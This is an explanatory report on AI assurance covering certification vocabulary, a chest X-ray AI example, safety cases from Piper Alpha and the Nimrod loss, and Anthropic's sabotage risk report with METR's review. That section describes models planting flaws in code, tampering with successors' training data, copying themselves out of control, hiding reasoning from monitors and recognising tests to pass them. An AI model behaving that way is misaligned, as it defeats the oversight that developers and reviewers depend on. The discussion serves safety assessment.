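# Standards and certification for AI assurance: how claims about AI systems are explained, audited, certified and measured

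## What AI assurance is, and what different kinds of evidence can show

AI assurance is the work of giving people good reason to believe a stated claim about an AI system, or about the organisation that builds or runs it. These people are usually outsiders, such as a hospital buying software, a regulator or an insurer. They mostly cannot inspect the system themselves, so they depend on evidence that others gather and on an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Engineers of flight controls and nuclear shutdown systems worked this way long before anyone applied the idea to AI. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the goal of that tradition as justified confidence. The current international vocabulary for the field, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), uses the same concepts of claim, argument and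 evidence.

Assuring an AI system starts with stating a specific claim about it, narrow enough for evidence to count against it. For example, the US regulator of medical devices, the FDA (2023), cleared qXR-PTX-PE, a tool from the Indian company Qure.ai, to analyse chest X-rays of adults for pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung, which can collapse it) and pleural effusion (fluid in the same space). If the software detects signs of either condition, it marks the case in the radiologist's worklist so that the radiologist can read it sooner. It does not send an alert or point to any part of the image. The clearance does not cover finding lung tumours, use on children, or clinical decisions based on the software's output alone.

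Small changes in how software is used can greatly affect its accuracy. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a different commercial product, Fujifilm's CXR-AID, on emergency and intensive-care patients X-rayed lying on their backs. The software found 61% of the pneumothoraces, including 97% of the large ones (more than 35 mm across on a CT scan, a detailed cross-sectional X-ray) but only 45% of the small ones. The strength of the claim "detects pneumothorax" therefore depends on the size of the pneumothorax and the patient's posture. Accuracy can also drift as patients, scanners and reporting standards change, which *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) gives as a reason for continuous monitoring. Because of this drift, a complete claim includes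 a version number and a date.

### Who checks, and who checks the checker

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process, person or organisation meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary maintained by two international standards organisations, provides the standard names for those who do the checking. A first party provides the thing being assessed or is itself being assessed; for an AI system, this is normally the developer. A second party, typically a customer, has a user's interest in the thing being assessed. ISO/IEC also include consumer groups and some product regulators in this category. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the thing being assessed.

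The label depends on who controls the assessment. A consultant who carries out an internal audit on the developer's behalf, and under its control, is doing first-party work. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and deal with conflicts of interest separately, under impartiality. A certifier can therefore be independent even if its income comes from the companies it assesses. Some AI researchers define third-party assessment more loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) counts an assessment as third-party if the assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this would include assessors from another department of the same company.

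Third-party schemes usually divide the work among several organisations. A standards body writes the requirements, and a certifier examines companies against them and issues certificates. An accreditation body then examines the certifier; in Britain this is the national accreditation service, UKAS. It vouches for the certifier's competence but does not re-examine every product the certifier has passed. A certificate can therefore show only that the standard's requirements were met. If a standard requires only a documented testing procedure, even a certificate from a competent, accredited certifier shows only that the company has one.

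Several of the words in this trade sound interchangeable and are not. The definitions below follow ISO/IEC, with illustrations for an X-ray tool.

| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Determining a characteristic by a set procedure | Running scans with known diagnoses through the software and counting the misses |
| Audit | Gathering evidence and judging it objectively against criteria fixed beforehand | Comparing the company's complaint files with the complaint procedure its standard requires |
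| Attestation | Issuing a statement that the subject meets the requirements | Any formal statement of conformity, whoever signs it |
| Declaration | Attestation by a first party | The manufacturer's own statement |
| Certification | Attestation by a third party | A certifier's statement about the manufacturer's quality system |
| Accreditation | Third-party attestation that an assessing body is competent, impartial and consistent | UKAS's recognition of that certifier |

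An attestation is issued only after a favourable decision, unlike a test or an audit, which can have an unfavourable result. A list of certificates therefore does not show how many applicants failed. Each attestation applies only within a stated scope and is not a legal guarantee by itself. Certification normally includes follow-up checks, called surveillance, and the issuer can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

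People use these terms more loosely in AI than the table suggests. Kim and colleagues use "audit" only for checks on a system's outcomes, mostly after release, and "assurance" for a broader review of process and outcomes throughout development. As ISO/IEC uses the term, an audit can cover a management system, a process or a product. Because the meaning varies, it helps to check what criteria an "AI audit" used before reading its conclusion.

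### Five grades of evidence

The evidence that developers and assessors offer for claims about AI falls into roughly five grades, in order of how little an outsider has to take on trust:

1. An explanation by the developer of what the system does and why it should work.
2. A structured argument, which breaks a main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each.
3. A certified process, where a third party confirms that the organisation follows stated procedures.
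4. An independent product test, where someone other than the developer measures the system itself.
5. A numerical failure claim with stated confidence: a limit on how often the system fails under given conditions, and a figure for how strongly the data support that limit.

These grades of evidence are not a strict ranking. A company can hold a clean process certificate and sell a mediocre product, because the certifier checked whether the company tests its software and acts on the results by its own rules, and may never have asked whether the results were good. Conversely, a product can score well in a test and then change the next month without any controls. Kim and colleagues therefore assess both process and outcomes, which they call "complementary but incomplete signals". They concede that they take the link from good process to good outcomes as a widely accepted premise, and that proving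 it would need long studies across many fields. The grade also doesn't show who produced the evidence, since a developer can publish a numerical claim about its own product's failures.

### One X-ray tool, five kinds of evidence

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to buy software that flags urgent chest X-rays. It starts with the developer's explanation, in this case Qure.ai's summary in the FDA file, which gives the intended use, the exclusions and the sources of the training images (74% from India, 20% from the European Union and 3.9% from the United States). The explanation is useful mainly for raising questions. An American hospital would want to know whether 3.9% is enough, which no explanation can settle.

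A structured argument would start from the hospital's goal, which is for sick patients to get treatment sooner. For flags to achieve that, the software has to detect the condition, and the flag has to reach the worklist quickly (ten seconds on average, by Qure.ai's figures). Radiologists then have to open flagged images first, without dangerously delaying other patients, and the rest of the hospital has to act on the earlier report. From this argument, the hospital could see which steps the developer has evidence for and which depend on its own staff and scanners. It still would not know whether each step is true, or whether the writer left out an inconvenient one.

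The hospital would learn from a process certificate that an outside body had examined how the company handles matters such as training data, complaints and updates, and had found the required procedures in use. The certificate would not show how many collapsed lungs the software misses. Regulatory approval can also leave gaps in the evidence. Qure.ai's broader product, qXR, is certified in Europe as a medical device, and some English hospitals already use it routinely. Yet NICE, which advises the English health service on treatments and technologies, lists it among 13 chest X-ray products that need more research for patients with suspected lung cancer.

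Product tests are the first type of evidence to provide real performance figures. For the FDA clearance, Qure.ai ran its software on 613 American scans from sites that had supplied no training data. Three experienced chest radiologists determined the correct answers. The software flagged 190 of the 201 scans with a pneumothorax, a sensitivity of 94.5%, and correctly did not flag 397 of the 412 without one, a specificity of 96.4%. The manufacturer ran the test and the regulator read the results, so it falls short of an independent test.

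The hospital would also have to work out what the figures mean for its own patients. A third of the test scans showed a pneumothorax. If only one in a hundred of the hospital's X-rays did, then 10,000 X-rays would include 100 cases, and the software would flag about 95 of them. It would also flag about 360 of the 9,900 X-rays without the condition. About four in five flags would therefore be false alarms, even with the same sensitivity and specificity as in the test.

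Results from independent tests can depend on where a system is tested and what it is measured against. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026) covers hospitals in two countries and found enough variation between centres to recommend local validation before routine use. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (2026), CT confirmed 3,573 abnormalities, but radiologists could see only 1,981 of them on the X-ray. The study calculated sensitivity on those visible abnormalities, so the figure excludes disease that the X-ray does not show.

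Accuracy is also only one step of the argument. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested whether prioritising suspicious X-rays leads to earlier CT scans and diagnoses, the step that a buyer might most easily take for granted. In their trial, qXR analysed 93,326 X-rays at five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days the software also moved suspicious images forward for immediate reporting; on the other days radiologists saw its markings but got no such prompt. Prioritisation cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the hospital's announcement, UCLH (2026), Woznitza said the bottleneck was in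 what happens after reporting.

Only 558 patients in the trial had lung cancer, so the estimate for time to diagnosis is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% shorter to 16% longer. A large gain is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. The interval for CT scans is narrower, from 7% shorter to 2% longer, though many of those scans were unrelated to the original X-ray. Both arms had the software, so the trial cannot show whether having AI is better than having none. Hospitals should not read the trial's sensitivity figures (79% for lung nodules, for example) as overall accuracy, because expert reviewers looked only at X-rays where the software and the radiologist's report disagreed.

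The manufacturer's pneumothorax test provides some of the evidence needed for a numerical claim about failures. Eleven misses in 201 cases give a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of 90.4% to 97.2%. For patients like those in the sample, the data are compatible with about 28 to 96 misses per thousand pneumothoraces. A hospital could plan around the upper figure, for instance when deciding how long an unflagged X-ray may wait. A few hundred scans are enough to estimate failure rates of this size, but Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing alone would take over 100,000 years to support the rates of one in a billion per hour used in aviation. The hospital still would not know whether its patients resemble the sample (only 12 of the 613 scans are known to come from the American South), whether the misses would be trivial or dangerous, or whether the figure would still hold after the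 next update.

### How the term entered AI policy

Much of this vocabulary reached AI policy through the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government advisory body. In April 2021, CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* distinguished compliance assurance, which compares a system with an existing standard, from risk assurance, which is an open-ended inquiry into how a system works and what harm it might do. People were using "audit" for both and expecting compliance checks to answer open questions about harm.

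The fuller plan came that December with CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). Its central distinction was between trust and trustworthiness: people can trust a system that does not deserve it, or refuse one that does. For the shape of an assurance engagement the CDEI borrowed five elements from accounting:

- a relationship between three parties (the responsible organisation, the practitioner and the user of the result)
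- an agreed subject matter
- suitable criteria
- sufficient and appropriate evidence
- a conclusion, which accountants give in a stronger or a weaker form

The CDEI expected a market of independent assurers to grow, but saw a risk that companies would commission checks that make them look good rather than the ones that matter.

The UK's AI assurance market did grow. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, though independent third-party firms were a fairly small part of the market. It also called the quality of their services "currently unclear". Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. The government judged the market too immature to get the full benefit of accrediting firms or certifying their methods, left the certification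 of AI products out of scope, and chose to build a profession first. In June 2026, almost five years after the first roadmap, the trade body techUK welcomed the launch of a consortium for that purpose in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). In its first year, the consortium is to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assurers need from their clients.

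The accountants' five elements cover the claim, the parties and the evidence. They leave out money and consequences, which is where the CDEI's worry about flattering checks lies. Five questions cover the whole ground, and they apply to a written safety argument as much as to a certificate or a crash statistic:

- What is claimed, about which system, in what use and for how long?
- Who checks: the developer, a customer or an independent body? And who checks the checker?
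- With what access? The UK government describes a range from documents alone to the inner workings of the model.
- Who pays, and can the payer shop around for a kinder assessor?
- What happens on failure: does anyone publish the finding, withdraw the certificate or stop the product?

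## Written safety arguments: the Nimrod aircraft and AI developers' reports

The easiest way for a developer to answer these questions is to write a document about its own system. For AI models the standard form is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They proposed a page or two for each trained model, covering its intended uses, training and test data, performance and known weaknesses. They also wanted results reported separately for different groups of people, since a good average can hide poor results for some groups. Their sample card for a smile detector listed error rates by age and gender.

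Leading developers now publish longer documents called system cards, which also cover the safeguards around the model. Some run past a hundred pages, but the extra pages don't let a reader check much more. Readers see the tests that the developer chose to report, and can rarely repeat them under the same conditions or tell how hard the developer tried to bring out the model's full ability. For example, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. The system card gives no results from very expensive set-ups, such as running the model a thousand times and taking a vote. METR, a non-profit that tests leading AI models, wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that it was plausible such a set-up would make Opus 4 reliable on many hour-long software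 tasks, but that this would not be strong evidence of danger.

Developers also leave things out on purpose. Anthropic removed text from its 2026 risk report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, where it expected the text to help people misuse AI, or to reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. Outsiders can still find gaps in what remains. MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the chemical and biological risk from Claude Mythos 5.1. As far as the group could tell, the newest automated test for the most serious kind of risk dated from an earlier model's system card. The group urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties.

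### How a safety case works

A safety case spells out the reasoning that a system card mostly leaves readers to work out from its results. The British Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

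The author starts with a top claim and the conditions under which it should hold, then splits that claim into smaller ones until each can be settled with evidence. At every split, the author has to explain why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. This explanation is the argument, and authors often skip it. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whose work the manual summarises, warned that an argument is unfounded without evidence, and that even a large amount of evidence is unexplained without an argument.

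Take an aircraft with a bay that holds both fuel pipes and a duct carrying hot air from the engines. A small safety case for that bay could look like this:

- **Top claim:** a fire in this bay will not destroy the aircraft in normal service.
- **Argument:** a fire needs fuel and something to ignite it, and it destroys the aircraft only if it keeps burning. Preventing any one of these is enough.
- **Sub-claim 1:** fuel almost never gets into the bay. *Evidence:* an estimate that a fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours.
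- **Sub-claim 2:** nothing in the bay will ignite fuel. *Evidence:* the duct carries hot air only while the engines start, and it has insulation.
- **Sub-claim 3:** if a fire did start, it would soon go out. *Evidence:* the bay has a fire detection and suppression system.

The last step is to look for counter-evidence, which safety engineers call defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. For example, a maintenance log that recorded many fuel leaks would rebut sub-claim 1. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, though the claim may still be true. If the author had worked from old drawings and never looked inside the bay, that would undercut all three sub-claims.

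The evidence for a complex system can fill a warehouse, so engineers write a shorter safety case report that summarises the argument and points to the evidence. They often also draw the argument as a tree diagram. Kelly thought that a company could produce the report without having a sound argument, and that an elaborate coloured diagram tended to make its makers and readers overconfident.

### Piper Alpha and the duty to make the case

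Britain's nuclear industry had to produce safety cases from 1965. The offshore oil industry followed after an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea production platform, on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The first was that regulations should require the operator to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

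According to HSE, the British workplace-safety regulator, the government made the regulations in November 1992 and they took effect on 31 May 1993. Operators then had a transitional period. *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* (Hudson, 1994) explained that running an installation without an HSE-approved safety case would be a criminal offence after the end of November 1995.

Under older workplace law, the government wrote specific rules for companies to follow after each kind of accident, but it couldn't write them fast enough to keep up with new technology. A 1974 law had already begun to replace such rules with general goals. The offshore regime required the operator to work out what could go wrong on its own platform and convince a regulator that it had the risks under control. Cullen also meant this exercise to be how the operator "demonstrates to itself the safety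 of its activities", and he wanted a continuing dialogue with the regulator instead of a single submission.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry into the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. He concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and collected in a bay beside one of the tanks, where a hot-air duct ignited it. His executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

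From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for military aircraft. Haddon-Cave judged that a competent one would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

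BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% ("over 30%", according to the Military Aviation Authority) "Unclassified". The two groups overlap, since the fire hazard from the hot-air duct, number H73, was in both. Many of the open hazards had only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that, at handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

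The ministry's team accepted the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ's representatives signed it off without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

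The evidence in the small safety case above comes from the real one, as the Military Aviation Authority describes it, and none of it held up:

| What the safety case stated | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The review counted 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988, and a leak a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |
| The duct carried hot air only during engine start | It routinely did so throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
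| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
| A system would detect and suppress a fire in the bay | The bay had neither detection nor suppression |

Maintenance staff could have corrected the first line of the table and aircrew the second, but neither group had a say. Few people at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, knew that the safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

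Haddon-Cave blamed the failure mainly on everyone's assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and that the safety case only had to document this. He therefore called the safety case a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

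Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to continue, but recommended that the armed forces write their own, keep them short and give front-line crews a major role. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", because their purpose is to manage risk and the name "safety case" already implies that the system is safe.

### Anthropic's sabotage report and METR's review

In October 2025 Anthropic published a document that closely resembles a safety case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considers whether the Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might act on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report concludes that the risk is "very low, but not fully negligible". This claim does not cover people misusing the models. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for obligations it might later take on under its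 own safety policy. Unlike an offshore operator, which needs its regulator's approval, Anthropic could sell the models without any regulator accepting the report.

The argument has two layers. The first goes through nine ways in which sabotage could happen. A model could, for example, plant hidden flaws in code, tamper with the training data of its successors, copy itself out of the company's control or distort decisions inside a government. For each pathway, the report lists the factors that reduce the risk and estimates how strong they are. The second layer consists of three claims that count against all nine pathways:

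1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of autonomous action.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

METR began its formal review on 20 August 2025. It saw the unredacted report and a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and could ask staff questions. It agreed with the overall conclusion and the first claim, and mostly agreed with the other two. Its final review lists nine minor issues, three significant ones and none serious enough to overturn the conclusion. An earlier version had listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and Anthropic changed the report in response to many of them.

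The main dispute was over the second claim. Models such as Opus 4 can write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic monitors some of that reasoning. Anthropic argued that a model with deceptive motives would have to work out an effective way to hide them without writing down its reasoning, and that this was very unlikely. METR replied that some kinds of concealment may be simple enough to need no written reasoning. A model could learn in training to keep quiet about a bad goal, or to recognise that it is being tested, much as a person acts on instinct.

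This also weakens the third claim. Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4 had no dangerous goals relied heavily on behavioural tests, and a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. METR's remaining significant objection was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research and training data. That difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and without any, current systems might be able to carry out such sabotage.

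METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. The case therefore relies on the first claim, which each more capable model is likely to weaken. METR recommended that Anthropic find ways to set an upper limit on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours.

METR's most useful step may have been to ask about training, which revealed a problem that no one could have caught by reading the published text. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out of its reasoning and still act on them. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions its assessment would depend on, including that no such penalties had been applied. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company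 looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

In its review, METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models, could interview only one employee, and could not publish the answers to its checklist. Anthropic could also check the text for confidential information before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

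### The problem of arguing for a known answer

People who write a safety case know from the start what it has to conclude, which encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and trust whatever supports an existing belief. Haddon-Cave called such safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because the writers argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe.

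Other industries had the same problem. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, warns its inspectors about a "good news culture" in which authors play down or argue away uncertainty. It has seen authors make an unsupported assumption early in a safety case and treat it as fact later. It has also found that when authors fall back on expert judgement, the experts usually agree with them. At Cullen's later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

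One reply is to make the search for counter-evidence part of the method. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter kind of safety case, asks authors to look for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument), record them and build counter-cases that argue for the opposite conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tries the method on a sample argument by Goemans and colleagues about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The argument includes the claim "Incident monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day". Goemans and colleagues recorded a defeater against the evidence for this claim but did not decide what to do about it. Under Assurance 2.0 they would have to refute it, reduce its effect or openly accept it as a remaining doubt.

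But the people looking for defeaters are often those who wrote the argument. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process, the search can suffer from the same confirmation bias and become superficial. It offers a classification of known defeaters as a first step towards such a process. The classification should help with familiar kinds of error, but probably less with failures that are new to AI.

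Independent reviewers are less attached to a safety argument's conclusion, but they also have to examine the argument and need enough access and expertise to challenge its author. QinetiQ was the Nimrod's independent adviser, but according to Haddon-Cave, its representatives asked no intelligent questions at the key meetings. METR, also an outside reviewer, asked follow-up questions that led Anthropic to correct its report.

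METR has since reviewed harder cases, including Anthropic's argument about the risk from AI models up to Claude Opus 4.6 automating AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that the argument overlooked the danger that AI could speed up research substantially while people still did part of the work.

Anthropic had its own model, Claude Mythos 5, review its risk report of August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave a copy of the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and published the model's review. That is wide access, but a reviewer that the company trained can hardly count as independent. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested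 an external review of the report but had not done so.

A safety case must also change with the system. British nuclear operators' licences require them to review theirs periodically, and ONR still finds cases for ageing plants that describe the plant as it was first built. AI models change much faster. The August report covered events only up to 15 July 2026, and Mowshowitz thought this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. In that report Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating of "very low", and The Next Web describes the increase as a response to uncertainty. Anthropic thus let events count against its own conclusion, whereas the Nimrod safety case did not count 30 years of fuel leaks against its conclusion.

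### Can confidence in an argument be a number?

Someone deciding whether to release a model may want to know, preferably as a number, how much confidence an argument deserves. One method is to put a probability on each sub-claim and combine them, but simply multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the sub-claims are independent. Suppose an assessor had been 95% confident in each of the three sub-claims about the Nimrod's bay. Any one of them, if true, would have been enough to save the aircraft, so the top claim fails only if all three are false. If they were independent, the chance of that would be 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. In fact all three were false, largely because nobody had checked them against the aircraft or with the people who flew and repaired it. An assessor could not have found this shared weakness from the sub-claims alone.

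Assurance 2.0 uses confirmation measures, which rate how well a piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim devised one such measure in 1952. Let P(E | C) be the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The measure is then

(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) ÷ (P(E | C) + P(E | not C)).

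The score runs from −1, where the evidence refutes the claim, through 0, where the evidence has no bearing on it, to 1. Suppose that a model without dangerous goals passes a behaviour test 95% of the time and a model with them passes 10% of the time. A pass then scores 0.85 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.81. If the dangerous model can recognise the test and so passes 90% of the time, a pass scores only 0.05 ÷ 1.85, or about 0.03. These figures are invented, but they show why METR's point about models recognising tests matters so much. If dangerous models can recognise a test, a pass can be almost useless as evidence that a model has no dangerous goals.

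Writing the formula down makes an assessor ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, a question that confirmation bias leads people to neglect. The answer usually still comes from someone's judgement. In its 2026 review of the section on automated research, METR cited its own finding that well-calibrated answers are hard to get from surveys similar to one Anthropic had relied on. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also leaves practitioners to decide how high a score is high enough, based on the system and the risks of releasing it.

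ONR has also seen operators use impressive-looking probability calculations, based on too little reliable data, to justify doing no further work. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed techniques in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). They found that proponents usually defended a technique with a single example in which it gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway constructed other examples in which the techniques gave implausible answers, and concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether a critical system should go into service.

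## Aviation software: failure targets that set the development process

Graydon and Holloway's doubts concern numbers that assessors calculate once an argument is finished. Civil aviation sets its numbers before anyone writes the software. Engineers assess how severe each possible failure on an airliner would be, and regulators publish a limit on how often failures of that severity may happen. For the worst failures, the limit is about one in a billion per hour of flight. Severity also determines how much work developers must do to keep mistakes out of the software. DO-178C, the document that lists this work, comes from RTCA, an American non-profit, and its European counterpart EUROCAE.

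### From a failure to a list of tasks

The manufacturer starts by asking how each function of the aircraft could go wrong. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, points out that a function that does the wrong thing is often more dangerous than one that stops. Engineers then sort the failures into five classes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, defines each class by the effects of the failure. A catastrophic failure would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A hazardous one might kill or seriously injure a few people, or overload the pilots so badly that they become unreliable. Major failures significantly reduce safety margins and may cause injuries, while minor ones slightly increase the crew's work. The fifth class, failures with no safety effect, includes the loss of in-flight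 entertainment.

Each class has a probability limit and a development assurance level, a grade from A to E that sets how much evidence the software needs. In the table, the limits come from the FAA, the level for each class comes from *DesCert* (2022), and the DO-178C requirements come from the list in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025).

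| Class of failure | Limit per flight hour | Level | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | About 1 in a billion | A | 71 | Every condition in every decision, with proof that each one matters |
| Hazardous | About 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | No set share of the code |
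| No safety effect | None | E | 0 | Nothing |

An objective is a result the developers have to achieve, such as code that complies with its requirements, mostly by methods they choose. For some objectives, someone outside the development team has to do the checking. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing aviation software, counts 33 such objectives at level A, 21 at level B and 8 at level C (other published counts are slightly lower). The checkers may work for the same company as the developers, so the checking can still be first-party work in ISO/IEC's terms.

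In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, accepts DO-178C as one way to meet the rules, though the standard is not itself law. EASA expects companies that use it to satisfy every objective for their level. Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO-178C* (2012) explains that regulators certify software as one aspect of an aircraft, not by itself.

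### An automatic landing in fog

Suppose an airliner can land itself in fog so thick that the pilots see the runway too late to take over. (The details of this example are invented, but the rules are the FAA's.) If the system switches itself off with a warning at 300 metres, the pilots can climb away and try again, so the failure might be classed as minor or major. If it steers the aircraft off course at 10 metres without a warning, people will probably die. The engineers therefore class undetected wrong guidance near the ground as catastrophic.

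The FAA normally treats weather that an aircraft is designed to land in as certain to occur, so the manufacturer can't argue that thick fog is rare. The manufacturer also can't spread the risk over a ten-hour flight, because this failure matters only during the landing. The limit is therefore about one in a billion per landing.

The FAA also forbids a catastrophic failure that results from a single fault, so the aircraft needs at least two computers that check each other. If a broken part makes each computer give wrong guidance once in 100,000 landings, and the faults are independent, both will be wrong on the same landing once in 10 billion, which is well inside the limit. But if both run the same program, a mistake in it can make them give the same wrong guidance, which the check won't detect. Multiplying the probabilities therefore works only for broken parts, and the manufacturer has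 to rely on level A development for mistakes in the program.

Much of that work is requirements tracing. Engineers start with an aim, such as a safe landing, and derive more and more detailed requirements until a programmer can implement them directly. One such requirement might be to raise the nose when the aircraft is below 15 metres, the two height sensors agree and the pilot has not ordered a climb. The developers record which lines of code carry out this requirement and which tests check it. A reviewer can then trace any requirement to its code, and any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. If a line has no requirement, either someone forgot to write the requirement down or the line shouldn't be there.

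The developers write their tests from the requirements, and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. This measurement is structural coverage. The nose-raising decision has three conditions, and the number of tests it needs depends on the level:

- **Level C:** one test, in which all three conditions hold and the program runs the command to raise the nose.
- **Level B:** two tests, since the decision also has to come out as "no" at least once.
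- **Level A:** four tests, one in which every condition holds and three in which exactly one of them fails. This shows that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Engineers call it modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC.

Testing every combination would take eight tests here and 1,024 for a decision with ten conditions, where MC/DC can need as few as 11. Rushby sees two further benefits in MC/DC. Tests written from the requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code, so developers must write detailed requirements to satisfy MC/DC. It also exposes code that no test can reach but that might still run in a situation nobody foresaw.

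By the end, the manufacturer has a file of plans, requirements, traces, reviews, test results and coverage measurements for the software. It still has to show, with simulator or flight tests where necessary, that failures affect the whole aircraft as it assumed in its analysis.

### The number that nobody measures

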